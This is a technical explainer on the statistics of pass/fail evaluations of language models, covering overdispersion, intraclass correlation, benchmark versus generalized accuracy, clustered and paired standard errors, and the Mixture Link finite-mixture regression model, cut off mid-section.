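# Hidden variation in pass/fail evaluations of language models: do mixture models give more honest uncertainty?

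## What does a reported pass rate estimate, and what is overdispersion?

An evaluation of a language model consists of a set of tasks or questions and a grader, usually a program, that marks each answer pass or fail. Developers and outside testers report the result as a pass rate with an error bar, such as 62% plus or minus 4 points. The usual formula for the error bar treats every answer as a toss of the same coin. But a model gets some questions right every time and others never, often for reasons that nobody has recorded.

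Biologists and epidemiologists encountered the same problem long ago in counts of hatched eggs and damaged cells. One remedy is to assume the data come from several hidden subpopulations, each with its own probability of success. *An Extension of Generalized Linear Models to Finite Mixture Outcome Distributions* (Raim, Neerchal and Morel, 2016) builds a regression model called Mixture Link on this idea. Whether such a model would give language model evaluations more trustworthy error bars depends first on what a pass rate estimates.

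### Items, attempts and the binomial model

Suppose a model tries six programming problems five times each (1 is a pass, 0 a fail):

| Item | Attempt 1 | Attempt 2 | Attempt 3 | Attempt 4 | Attempt 5 | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

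Each row is an *item*, meaning one task, question or test prompt, and N is the number of items, here 6. An *attempt* is one sampled run of the model on one item, and K is the number of attempts per item, here 5. Attempts on the same item can come out differently because a language model picks its words partly at random. Each item has a *success probability*, θ, which is the chance that one attempt on it passes. We can't observe θ directly, and several values may be consistent with the same results. Item 3 passed four times out of five, which fits θ = 0.8 best but also fits 0.6 or 0.95 fairly well. The *pass rate*, p, is the average of θ over the items of interest. The obvious estimate of p is the share of attempts in the table that passed, 15 out of 30, or 50%.

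The simplest way to put an error bar on a pass rate is to use the binomial model. It assumes that all attempts share one success probability, p, and that they are independent, so the outcome of one gives no information about the others. The chance of exactly y passes in n attempts is then (n choose y) pʸ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʸ. The standard error of the observed share, roughly its typical distance from p over many repeats of the evaluation, is √(p(1 − p)/n). With 30 attempts and a share of 50%, the standard error is 9 points. Going 1.96 standard errors either way gives a range from 32% to 68%. If both assumptions held, a range built this way would contain p about 95% of the time. Real benchmarks are bigger, though not always by much. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, applies the formula to HumanEval, a coding test of 164 problems, and gets a standard error of 4 points for a model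 that passes half of them. The gap between two such models must be at least 11 points to be statistically significant, unless the analyst compares them problem by problem.

The pass rate often depends on features the tester has recorded, such as the language of the prompt or the length of the task. Logistic regression models this by setting the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), equal to a weighted sum of those features, which keeps p between 0 and 1 whatever the weights are. Harrison (2015), in *A comparison of observation-level random effect and Beta-Binomial models for modelling overdispersion*, illustrates the method with an imaginary lizard species whose eggs hatch more often when the lizard has eaten more prey, and slightly less often when it is large. Each clutch corresponds to an item and each egg to an attempt. Logistic regression is a generalized linear model, a type of model that links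 the mean of an outcome to a regression. In its ordinary form, it still assumes that items with the same recorded features have the same p and that their pass counts are binomial.

### More variation than coin tosses allow

If every item in the table had θ = 0.5, the number of passes per item would have a variance of 5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.25, and only one item in sixteen would have all passes or all fails. The variance in the table is 5.9, and four of the six items have all passes or all fails. This is *overdispersion*, which means that counts of passes vary more than they would under a binomial distribution with one common success probability. The ratio of the two variances, here 4.7, is a rough measure of it. The crudest remedy keeps the binomial model and multiplies its standard errors by the square root of that ratio. Harrison objects that this corrects every standard error by the same factor,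 whether or not they are all wrong to the same degree.

Overdispersion can also be too slight to notice by eye. Hjort (2026), in *Overdispersed and Markovian Children*, examines nineteenth-century records of the first eight children in 38,495 Saxon families. If every child had the same 0.484 probability of being a girl, about 192 families would have had eight boys and 117 would have had eight girls. The actual counts were 264 and 161. The variance of the counts was only 8% above the binomial value, and with 500 families nobody could have distinguished this excess from chance.

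In evaluations, the most obvious cause is that items differ. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models five times on each of 99 recent LeetCode programming problems. On average, a model either passed all five attempts or failed all five on 80% of the problems. The *intraclass correlation*, ρ, measures these differences between items. It is the variance of θ across items divided by p(1 − p), so it is 0 when all items are alike and 1 when every item always passes or always fails. It gets its name because it is also the correlation between the outcomes of two attempts on the same randomly chosen item (Bay and Yearick, 2026, *When More Sampling Hurts*).

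For the Saxon families, ρ is about 0.012. It is much higher on language model benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues found a median of 0.74 across the 14 models they could run with consistent settings, and Bay and Yearick found 0.41 to 0.61 for older Llama 3 models on two sets of mathematics problems. The exact figure depends on the set-up. Zhou and colleagues sampled at a fairly low temperature (the setting that controls how random a model's choices are), and more randomness would probably have lowered ρ, as would a benchmark with more problems of middling difficulty.

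Attempts on one item can also be correlated beyond what its difficulty explains. *Testing the binomial fixed effects logit model*, an econometric paper on women's labour supply, lists this dependence, or "contagion", as a separate cause of overdispersion. Counts alone may not distinguish contagion from variation in the underlying probability. Hjort fitted two models to the Saxon data. One let the probability of a girl vary between families, and the other used a single probability for everyone but made each child slightly more likely to have the same sex as the one before. A measure of misfit fell from 159 under the binomial to 13.6 with varying probabilities and 13.2 with dependent births.

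Repeated sessions can separate dependence between runs from differences among items. Bay and Yearick used five independent sessions in which a small Llama model answered 500 mathematics problems 256 times each. An item's success rate varied between sessions by little more than ordinary sampling noise. On the scale of ρ, the dependence was about 0.0007, compared with 0.40 for the differences among items. That was one model at one fixed setting, and commercial services are less consistent. Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, sent the same 70 requests to several services five times a day on two days. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave each request the same label in all five runs within a day, but the label changed on the second day for one or two requests, depending on the access route. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) describes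 a possible mechanism: when a server reuses stored computation from earlier requests, a benchmark score depends partly on what the server handled before. Zhou and colleagues sent all five runs of a problem in one batch job, so they could not have detected drift from day to day. The available figures suggest that dependence matters much less than differences among items, but few evaluators have checked.

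Overdispersion can also come from a recorded feature that the analyst left out of the regression. For example, a benchmark might have half its items in English, where θ is always 0.9, and half in Swahili, where θ is always 0.5. Analysed together, the items have p = 0.7 and ρ = 0.19. Adding language to the regression removes the overdispersion, because all items within a language have the same θ. If nobody had recorded the language, the same results would look like unexplained differences in difficulty, so how much variation is "hidden" depends on the tester's records as well as on the model and the items.

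### Lumps and curves

A *finite mixture* is a distribution built from J hidden subpopulations, each with its own success probability θ. The subpopulations' shares, π₁ to π_J, are called *mixing proportions* and sum to one. Each item belongs to one subpopulation, and all its attempts have that subpopulation's θ. The bilingual benchmark without its language labels is a mixture with J = 2, mixing proportions of one half each, and a mean of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7. Mixture Link ties a single regression, whose value Raim and colleagues write as ϑ, to that overall mean. It also has a *shared mixing structure*, meaning that J, π and a spread parameter κ are the same for every observation.

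The *beta-binomial* replaces the lumps with one smooth curve. It assumes that θ varies across items according to a beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1 and can be humped, flat or U-shaped depending on its two parameters, α and β. The mean is α/(α + β), and ρ is 1/(α + β + 1). Statisticians often write κ for α + β, so a larger κ means less variation. A larger κ also means less variation in Mixture Link, but κ is a different quantity there.

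The two descriptions can agree on the mean and on ρ and still imply different things about repeated attempts. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k attempts on an item passes, and *Pass^k* the chance that all k pass. For a pass rate of 70%:

| How θ varies across items | Pass@5 | Pass^5 |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all (θ = 0.7) | 99.8% | 16.8% |
| Two subpopulations, at 0.9 and 0.5 | 98.4% | 31.1% |
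| Beta distribution with the same mean and ρ | 97.4% | 29.4% |

Ignoring the variation nearly halves Pass^5, while the choice between two subpopulations and a beta distribution changes it by less than two percentage points. The choice matters more for rare outcomes. The chance of failing all five attempts is 0.2% with no variation, 1.6% with two subpopulations and 2.6% with the beta distribution. An analyst can also combine the two descriptions, as Ascari and Migliorati (2021) do in *A new regression model for overdispersed binomial data accounting for outliers*, where each of two subpopulations follows a beta-binomial distribution.

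### This benchmark, or items like these?

The pass rate averages θ over "the items of interest", and evaluators often don't say which items those are. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish two possibilities in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *Benchmark accuracy* is the pass rate on exactly the items in the benchmark. *Generalized accuracy* is the pass rate on a wider population of items, with the benchmark treated as a sample from it.

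*Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (Ye, 2026) illustrates the difference between benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy with an extreme case, in which half the items have θ = 0 and the other half have θ = 1. Every run of the benchmark gives exactly 50%, so there is no uncertainty about benchmark accuracy. With 100 such items and one attempt each, the binomial formula still gives a standard error of 5 points. That is about right for generalized accuracy, since another 100 items from the same population could easily include 45 or 55 that the model can solve.

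Real data show the same split in a milder form. When Zhou and colleagues pooled all of a model's runs into one binomial interval, it was typically about twice as wide as it should have been for benchmark accuracy and about half as wide for generalized accuracy. The choice between the two accuracies can also change a ranking. *New Report*, NIST's announcement of its work, notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

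Wang would have evaluators report benchmark accuracy only in special cases, such as a published set of driving-test questions or a list of famous open problems, because most people want to know about an ability and not about particular questions. Ye is more accepting of benchmark accuracy and considers it proper for comparing two models on the same problems. Wang seems right when readers treat a score as a measure of an ability, as most do. But generalized accuracy needs a population to generalize to, and test builders don't always draw their items at random from one. Zhou and colleagues used the newest public problems, and they concede that calling these a random sample is an idealisation.

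### What makes an interval honest

A *confidence interval* for p comes from a procedure that would capture the true p in a given share of repeated evaluations, usually 95%. A 95% *credible interval*, the Bayesian counterpart, contains p with 95% probability, given the data and a prior distribution for the unknowns. A *prediction interval* is a range for a new observed result, such as the number of passes in five attempts on a fresh item. More data will not shrink it to a point, because the new result is itself random. If every item had θ = 0.5, a range from one to four passes would contain the results for 94% of fresh items, but only two of the six items in the table at the start fall inside it. Raim and colleagues found that Mixture Link widened prediction intervals, which doesn't show how it affects an interval for p.

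An interval is "honest" here if it contains the stated quantity at the rate given by its level, so an honest 95% interval contains it 95% of the time. Statisticians call the actual frequency *coverage*. A wider interval is not automatically more honest, because a "95%" interval that contains the quantity 99.9% of the time misstates the uncertainty, just as one that contains it 70% of the time does.

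Intervals often fall short of their stated coverage. In Ye's simulations of fixed benchmarks, this happened in 41 of 135 settings with a standard bootstrap, which recomputes the estimate on random resamples of the items. Modelling the overdispersion improves coverage but doesn't guarantee that it reaches the stated level. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) simulated repeated judgments by language models, with ten ratings per item. As ρ rose, coverage fell from 96% to 20% for the binomial model and from 96% to 44% for the beta-binomial.

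Checking coverage requires knowing the true value, which is known only in simulations, so analysts usually compare fitted models by a score. Most scores start from the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability a model assigns to the observed data. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) is −2 times the highest log-likelihood the model can reach, plus the logarithm of the number of observations for each parameter. The deviance information criterion (DIC) averages −2 times the log-likelihood over the parameter values that remain plausible after seeing the data, and adds a penalty for the effective number of parameters. The Watanabe–Akaike information criterion (WAIC) averages the probability of each observation over those plausible values, and adds a penalty that grows with how much each observation's log-likelihood varies among them. Expected log predictive density (ELPD) is the average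 log-probability the fitted model would assign to new data. Analysts often estimate it by leaving out observations in turn. Lower values are better for BIC, DIC and WAIC, and higher values are better for ELPD.

A model can have the best WAIC and still produce intervals that usually miss the true value. Ascari and Migliorati simulated 1,000 datasets in each of several scenarios and checked how often each model's interval covered the true regression slope. When the data were beta-binomial, with a ρ of only about 0.01 but about 200 trials per count, the binomial model's interval covered the slope 72% of the time, the beta-binomial's 93% and their two-part mixture's 95%. In another scenario, the data came from a rougher mixture that none of the three models matched. Their mixture had the best WAIC in every dataset, but its interval covered the slope only 15% of the time, compared with 20% for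 the binomial and 32% for the beta-binomial.

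## When does variation among items make a pass rate more uncertain?

The error bar on a pass rate reflects how much the rate would vary if someone repeated the evaluation. Differences among items can increase or decrease that variation, depending on whether the repeat uses new items or the same ones. Some short algebra gives the size of the effect and shows that little of the calculation needs a mixture model.

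### The variance of a pass rate

Suppose an evaluator runs a model K times on each of N items and reports the share of all NK attempts that passed. One attempt on an item with success probability θ has variance θ(1 − θ), so the average of K independent attempts on it has variance θ(1 − θ)/K. If the evaluator repeated the test on the same items, only this run-to-run noise would change the result, so the variance of the pass rate would be the average of θ(1 − θ) across the items, divided by NK.

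The average of θ(1 − θ) is p minus the average of θ², and the average of θ² is p² plus the variance of θ. By the definition of the intraclass correlation, the variance of θ is ρp(1 − p). Substituting this gives:

Same items: variance = p(1 − p)(1 − ρ)/(NK)

If the repeat used N new items from the same population, their average difficulty would change too. That adds the variance of θ divided by N, which is ρp(1 − p)/N. The sum simplifies to:

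New items: variance = p(1 − p)[1 + (K − 1)ρ]/(NK)

The first formula applies to benchmark accuracy and the second to generalized accuracy. *Beyond the Singular* (Zhang, Cai and Chen, 2025) derives an equivalent of the second for language model benchmarks. The binomial formula for NK independent attempts, p(1 − p)/(NK), agrees with both when ρ = 0. Any variation among items lowers the variance for the same items below the binomial value. It also raises the variance for new items above that value, but only if K is greater than 1.

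Now take a benchmark of 100 items, half with θ = 0.9 and half with θ = 0.1. The pass rate is 0.5, the variance of θ is 0.4² = 0.16, and ρ is 0.16/0.25 = 0.64. For generalized accuracy, assume the items are a random sample from a large population with the same even split. The standard errors, in percentage points, are:

| Attempts per item (K) | Binomial, all attempts pooled | Generalized accuracy | Benchmark accuracy |
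|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 4.1 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 4.0 | 0.3 |

With ten attempts per item, an evaluator using the binomial formula would report a 95% interval of 50% plus or minus 3.1 points. That interval is far too narrow for generalized accuracy, which it would contain only about 55% of the time, and far too wide for benchmark accuracy, which it would contain about 99.9% of the time. The same hidden variation causes both errors, so an evaluator has to choose which accuracy to estimate before deciding whether to widen or narrow the interval.

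### One attempt per item

In the first row of the table, the standard error for generalized accuracy equals the binomial one for any value of ρ, because the term (K − 1)ρ is zero when K = 1. A randomly chosen item passes with probability 0.5 whether every item has θ = 0.5 or half have θ = 0.9 and half have θ = 0.1. With one attempt on each of 100 randomly chosen items, any given sequence of passes and fails is equally likely in both cases, so no statistical test can tell them apart. In *reference on unidentifiability of observation-level variance in Bernoulli variables?*, a post to a statistics mailing list, Bolker (2011) quotes Peter Dalgaard for the general rule that an outcome that can only be 0 or 1 has variance p(1 − p), even if p itself varies.

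With one attempt per item, Mixture Link gives each outcome the same probability as ordinary logistic regression does, because only the overall mean ϑ affects the chance of a pass. So the data can't show how many subpopulations there are or how far apart they lie. If a Bayesian analysis of such data produced a wider interval, the extra width would come from the prior. Generalized accuracy needs no correction anyway, since the 5 points already include the differences among items.

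The uncertainty in benchmark accuracy is harder to estimate. With one attempt per item, the standard error in this example is 5 × √(1 − ρ) points, which could be anywhere from 0 to 5, and the results don't show where in that range it falls. The evaluator can report the binomial interval as a cautious upper limit on the uncertainty or run the benchmark again. Zhou and colleagues recommend two or three runs, which is enough for a rough estimate of ρ.

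Bolker notes, however, that overdispersion can be detected when the outcomes fall into known groups. Several attempts at one item form such a group, as do several questions about one passage.

### How pooling creates false precision

In the example, ten attempts on each of 100 items produce 1,000 results, but they give only as much information about generalized accuracy as roughly 148 attempts on 148 different items. That is 1,000 divided by 1 + (K − 1)ρ, a factor survey statisticians call the *design effect*, which here is 6.76. Even unlimited attempts on the same 100 items would be worth only N/ρ, or about 156, attempts on different items. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* reports similarly small gains from repeated ratings by language models acting as graders. On the VerifyBench benchmark, ten ratings of one item were worth between 1.07 and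 1.81 independent ratings, depending on the model and prompt.

*GYROval* (2026), a paper on measuring cultural values in language models, connects this to an old warning in experimental science against what Hurlbert called "sacrificial pseudoreplication", which is pooling repeated measurements of one unit as if they came from separate units. Miller (2024) applies the warning to language model evaluations in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, pointing out that a standard error pooled over all NK answers is wrong because answers to the same question aren't independent.

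The mistake still appears in advice to evaluators. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) reports runs of AI agents on two benchmarks, GAIA and FRAMES, with up to 64 trials per question. Its recommended protocol starts with the pooled binomial formula, in which the variance falls as the number of trials grows. It later gives the correct two-part variance, in which the part due to differences among questions doesn't fall with more trials. In the paper's own data, GPT-5 with web search passed 44.2% of the time on the hardest level of GAIA, which has 26 questions, with ρ = 0.63. The pooled formula gives this pass rate a standard error of 1.2 percentage points, while the two-part formula for new items gives 7.8.

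Zhou and colleagues tested how pooling affects coverage by simulating 1,000 datasets for each of three models. Each dataset had 99 problems and five runs per problem, with θ drawn from beta distributions matched to the real results. The pooled 95% interval contained generalized accuracy in only 60% to 72% of datasets, but contained benchmark accuracy in at least 99.6%. An interval designed for benchmark accuracy contained it in 91% to 94.5% of datasets, but contained generalized accuracy in as few as 12%, so even a correct interval can badly mislead a reader who takes it to describe a wider ability.

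### Item averages are enough for the error bar

The correction for generalized accuracy takes one line of code. The analyst averages the K attempts on each item, computes the standard deviation of the N averages, and divides by √N. In the example, the averages have a variance of 0.16 from differences among items plus 0.09/10 = 0.009 from run-to-run noise, so the standard error is √(0.169/100), or 4.1 points, which matches the formula. The analyst needn't know ρ or suspect that there are two subpopulations. For the six programming problems in the first table of the previous section, the same calculation gives a standard error of 20 points instead of the binomial 9, although six items are too few to trust either number much.

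A *clustered standard error* gives nearly the same answer but is calculated from individual attempts, with each item treated as a cluster. It starts with the ordinary variance and, for every pair of attempts on the same item, adds the product of their deviations from the mean. If attempts on the same item tend to pass or fail together, these products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. With equal numbers of attempts per item, the result differs from the item-average version only by a factor of √((N − 1)/N), a difference of half a percent for N = 100 items.

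An analyst can also bootstrap the interval by resampling whole items, keeping all the runs on each item together. A post on the job site Indeed's engineering blog compares several methods on simulated data with 200 items and five runs each. Resampling whole items gave 95.2% coverage, and the ordinary formula based on item averages gave 94.7% with almost identical widths. Also resampling the runs within each item made the intervals 31% wider and raised coverage to 98.9%, because this counts the run-to-run noise roughly twice.

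Zhou and colleagues nevertheless prefer the two-level version, which gave them coverage of 95% to 96%. The results differ because the simulated data did. Indeed's simulation had a ρ of only 0.025, so nearly all its variance was run-to-run noise. Zhou and colleagues simulated values of ρ from 0.59 to 0.96, and in that range counting the noise twice adds less than 5% to the interval's width. Resampling whole items is the safer default because it works in both situations.

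Another shortcut, taking a majority vote over the runs on each item and treating it as a single result, changes the quantity being estimated from single-run accuracy to the accuracy of the vote. If every item has θ = 0.7, a majority of three attempts is right 78% of the time, so with enough items an interval for the vote's accuracy will exclude 70%. In Indeed's simulation with five runs, coverage of single-run accuracy fell to zero.

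These methods need enough items, and more attempts per item won't make up for having too few. *GYROval* cites a common minimum of about 50 clusters and reports that with only 11 to 20, a test meant to have a 5% false positive rate has a rate of 8% to 12%.

The standard error for benchmark accuracy should include only run-to-run noise. The natural estimate of this noise averages θ̂(1 − θ̂) over the items, where θ̂ is an item's observed pass rate. This estimate is too small because θ̂ fits the observed attempts more closely than the true pass rate does. With K attempts per item, multiplying by K/(K − 1) removes the bias. The multiplier is undefined when K = 1, which is another sign that this standard error can't be estimated from one attempt per item.

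### Related items

Items can also be related to each other. A reading test may have a dozen questions about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage may fail most of them. Miller's main use of clustered standard errors is for such cases, with the passage as the cluster. He calculated them for Anthropic models on three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Ordinary standard error | Clustered standard error |
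|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 passages | 0.44 | 1.34 |
| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 passages | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| MGSM (multilingual mathematics) | 2,500 | 250 problems | 0.86 | 1.62 |

MGSM consists of 250 problems, each in ten languages. Its clustered standard error is 1.88 times the ordinary one. In the design effect formula, with translations in place of attempts, that ratio implies a correlation of about 0.28 between scores on two translations of the same problem. One attempt per question is enough to reveal this kind of overdispersion because the evaluator knows which questions belong together. Without a record of the passages or translations, only the ordinary standard error would have been available, and it would have been too small. Miller argues that, for the same reason, the intervals in Meta's report on its Llama 3 models are probably too narrow for reading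 tests.

*GYROval* cites Abadie and colleagues for the principle that whether to cluster depends on how the researchers sampled the data or assigned treatments, so correlation alone doesn't settle the question. An evaluator who treats the 250 MGSM problems as a sample of school mathematics should cluster by problem. If the aim is to report performance on only those problems in those languages, the error bar should not include the differences among problems.

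### More items or more attempts?

Under the formula for new items, repetition can reduce the standard error for generalized accuracy only so far. As K grows, the standard error approaches √ρ times its single-attempt value. In the worked example, it can fall from 5 points to no lower than 4. Unlimited repetition would narrow the interval by 14% for the median model in Zhou and colleagues' data, and by 23% for the most variable model. Repetition helps more when models are less consistent. Zhang and colleagues sampled 50 answers per question from Llama 3.1 8B on MuSR, a set of 756 reasoning problems, and got a standard error of 1.00 points, compared with 1.65 for a single deterministic answer to each question.

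When the only limit is the total number of attempts, the standard error is smallest if each attempt uses a different item. Mustahsan and colleagues give an example with 400 attempts, where the variance among items is five times the variance among runs on the same item. Testing 100 items four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than testing ten items 40 times each.

Items are rarely free, though, especially when someone has to write and check them. Zhou and colleagues derive the best number of attempts per item, K = √(c(1 − ρ)/ρ), where c is the cost of a new item divided by the cost of one attempt. If ρ is 0.64 and an item costs as much as 100 attempts, the best K is about 7 or 8. On their benchmark, repetition is worthwhile once an item costs more than about 3.5 attempts, but the exact K matters little. Even if items cost ten times the amount at which five attempts is ideal, using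 five would make the interval only 1.3% wider than using the best K.

Miller advises against lowering the model's temperature to reduce noise. On a true/false test where θ is spread evenly between 0 and 1 at normal temperature, ρ is 1/3. At zero temperature the model always gives its more likely answer, so it either always passes or always fails each item. This removes the run-to-run noise, but it raises ρ to 1 and triples the variance that repeated runs cannot remove. Wang similarly found that lowering the temperature from 0.8 to 0.2 on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, reduced run-to-run noise and increased the variation among questions, with little change in the total for comparisons between models.

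### NIST's comparison of three methods

Data from 22 recent language models show the same pattern as the worked example. Keller and colleagues evaluated the models on three benchmarks for the NIST report, and NIST's web summary compares the intervals from three methods on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The *simple average* method divides the standard deviation of the results by the square root of the number of questions. The *regression-free* method uses repeated trials and a variance formula suited to the chosen target. The *generalized linear mixed model* (GLMM) is a logistic regression with a random term for each question's difficulty.

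| Method | Interval for benchmark accuracy | Interval for generalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Simple average | Much too wide | Valid, and the widest of the three |
| Regression-free | Valid and much narrower | Valid and somewhat narrower |
| Mixed model | Not in the comparison | Narrowest, if its assumptions hold |

All the methods gave similar estimates of accuracy. The simple average's standard error corresponds to the 5 points in the first row of the worked example, which is appropriate for generalized accuracy but too large for benchmark accuracy. Repeated trials reduce the standard error modestly for generalized accuracy and a great deal for benchmark accuracy. In the worked example, ten attempts per item reduce it to 4.1 points and 0.9 points, respectively.

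The mixed model's result matters most for judging mixture models because the model, like Mixture Link, describes hidden differences among items with an explicit probability distribution. Yet it made the intervals for generalized accuracy narrower. The regression-free interval was already valid, so it left out no uncertainty for the model to add. The model gained precision by assuming more about the data, and if those assumptions are wrong, its intervals may be too narrow. NIST says that a GLMM offers some ways to check them.

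NIST also used the mixed model to estimate how difficult each question was for the tested models. Chemistry questions were harder than physics or biology questions, but the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to the estimates. Adjusting for those labels would therefore have left most of the variation among questions unexplained.

### Comparing two models on the same items

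Most readers of a benchmark want to know which of two models is better, and in that comparison much of the variation among items can cancel. Wang divides the variance of a single attempt into *data noise*, from the choice of questions, and *prediction noise*, from the model answering the same question differently. In the worked example, the data variance is 0.16 and the prediction variance is 0.09, which add up to p(1 − p) = 0.25.

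When models A and B answer the same questions, the variance of the difference between their scores is Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B). The covariance is positive if the same questions tend to be hard for both models. It comes entirely from the data noise, because the two models' answers to a given question are sampled independently. A *paired* analysis accounts for the covariance by computing the difference on each question, then the standard error of those differences.

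Suppose model A has the example's success probabilities, 0.9 and 0.1, and model B is 4 points better on every item, at 0.94 and 0.14. With ten attempts per item, treating the two scores as unrelated gives their difference a standard error of 5.8 points, so a 4-point gap could easily be chance. Pairing the scores by item removes all the data noise, because the true gap is the same on every item. The standard error falls to 1.3 points, which puts the gap three standard errors from zero. The paired standard error also applies to benchmark accuracy here, because a new sample of items would have the same true gap.

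Repeated attempts also help more when the comparison is paired. Going from one attempt per item to ten reduces the standard error of model A's own score from 5.0 points to 4.1, and that of the paired difference from 4.2 to 1.3. Wang's estimates for HumanEval, the coding test with 164 problems, follow this pattern. The standard error of a typical difference between two models is about 6 points with neither pairing nor averaging over many attempts, 4 points with either one, and 1 to 2 points with both. Using both reduces the smallest detectable gap from about 12 points to between 2 and 4.

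Across the evaluations Wang examined, prediction noise was usually larger than data noise in paired comparisons of models. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, the standard error from prediction noise was about twice that from data noise. The differences between item averages still contain some prediction noise, which has to be subtracted to estimate data noise. With five attempts per question on MATH500, failing to subtract it gave a typical error of 70% in the data variance, even with 2,000 resampled questions.

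Pairing doesn't guarantee a clear ranking. Zhou and colleagues used paired comparisons with five runs per problem, but 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs in their ranking of 16 models remained unresolved. Some of those models had nearly equal scores, and the test had only 99 problems. The low sampling temperature probably also contributed.

Pairing still leaves variation in the *difference* between the models, which can be large. Indeed's blog reports a paired comparison of two prompts for the same model on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, with five runs per question. One prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning and the other for a direct answer. For Gemma 3 12B on mathematics, reasoning raised accuracy by 42 points, but it helped on some questions and not others. The intraclass correlation (ρ) of the difference was 0.89, and five runs gave an interval only 3% narrower than one run did. For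 Qwen 3 8B, accuracy with the two prompts differed by 1 point and ρ was 0.02. Five runs made the interval less than half as wide, which was enough to show that direct answers were slightly better.

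## How can one regression set the mean of a mixture of subpopulations?

Averaging the attempts on each item gives a valid error bar for generalized accuracy without modeling the hidden differences. A model of those differences can relate the pass rate to recorded features of the items and predict how many of ten attempts on a new item will pass. Mixture Link does both, using one regression for the overall pass rate and a set of hidden subpopulations whose pass rates average to that rate.

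In an evaluation, each observation would be the number of times a model passes one item in K attempts. The regression's inputs, or covariates, would be the item's recorded features, and the subpopulations would be kinds of item that nobody has labelled. Raim's (2014) doctoral thesis, *Computational Methods in Finite Mixtures using Approximate Information*, gives the example of a "primary" subpopulation mixed with a "contamination" subpopulation. Statisticians use "contamination" for any unwanted data mixed in with the rest. In a benchmark, it could be questions that leaked into the model's training data, which the model passes more often than its ability warrants.

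### One regression or several

The established alternative is a *finite mixture of regressions*, in which each subpopulation has its own regression. The analyst estimates one set of coefficients for the leaked questions, another for the rest, and the share of questions in each group. Statisticians still develop such models. For example, *Cluster-weighted modeling for count data with excess zeros and mixed-type covariates* (2026) gives each component its own regression for the mean and treats the overall mean as a separate function.

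This works well for an analyst who cares about the subpopulations themselves, but it is awkward for one who wants a feature's effect on the overall pass rate, because no coefficient measures that. Suppose half the items have log-odds of 2 and half have log-odds of −2, so θ is 0.88 or 0.12 and the overall pass rate is 50%. A better prompt then adds 1 to the log-odds of every item. The two values of θ rise to 0.95 and 0.27, and the overall pass rate rises to 61%. The prompt's coefficient is 1 in both regressions, but the log-odds of the overall pass rate rise only from 0 to 0.45.

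Raim and Neerchal, in *Modeling Overdispersion in Binomial Data with Regression Linked to a Finite Mixture* (2013), call the mixture of regressions "conditional modeling" and their own approach, Mixture Link, "marginal modeling". A logistic regression with a random term for each item, like the one NIST used, is also conditional. Mixture Link applies the regression directly to the overall pass rate, so its coefficient for the prompt would be 0.45.

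Mixture Link also needs fewer parameters. With six coefficients per regression and three subpopulations, a mixture of regressions has 20 parameters (18 coefficients and two free mixing proportions), while Mixture Link has nine. A mixture of regressions can still give the overall pass rate for any item, by averaging the subpopulations' predictions in proportion to their shares. So Mixture Link's advantage is that it is a simpler model, with one coefficient per feature.

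### A mean that is not a parameter

The binomial formula contains p, so in ordinary logistic regression the analyst simply replaces p with the value from the regression. For a mixture, the probability of y passes is

Σ πⱼ (K choose y) θⱼʸ(1 − θⱼ)ᴷ⁻ʸ, summed over the J subpopulations.

This contains the mixing proportions πⱼ and the success probabilities θⱼ, but not p. The overall pass rate is the sum π₁θ₁ + … + π_Jθ_J, and many combinations give the same total. If the mixing proportions are 0.2 and 0.8, success probabilities of (0.5, 0), (0.3, 0.05) and (0.1, 0.1) all give a pass rate of 10%.

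Raim and colleagues therefore work with the set of all combinations that give the right total:

A(p, π) = {(θ₁, …, θ_J) : every θⱼ is between 0 and 1, and Σ πⱼθⱼ = p}

This set is a line segment across a square when there are two subpopulations, and a flat polygon through a cube when there are three. Changing an item's covariates changes p, which moves the segment or polygon, but the mixing proportions stay the same.

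Raim and Neerchal assume that each item's combination is a random draw from the set and average over the possible draws, because estimating a separate combination for every item would add new unknowns with each item. Averaging requires a probability distribution on the set, which they build from its corners.

### Finding the corners

For J = 2, the corners are the two ends of the segment. At one end θ₁ is as large as possible, and at the other it is as small as possible:

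- **Largest θ₁:** (p/π₁, 0) if p is at most π₁, and otherwise (1, (p − π₁)/π₂).
- **Smallest θ₁:** (0, p/π₂) if p is at most π₂, and otherwise ((p − π₂)/π₁, 1).

With π = (0.2, 0.8) and p = 0.1, the corners are (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.125). At the first corner, the larger subpopulation never passes, so the smaller one has to pass 50% of the time to bring the average to 10%. At the second, the smaller one never passes, so the larger one has to pass 12.5% of the time.

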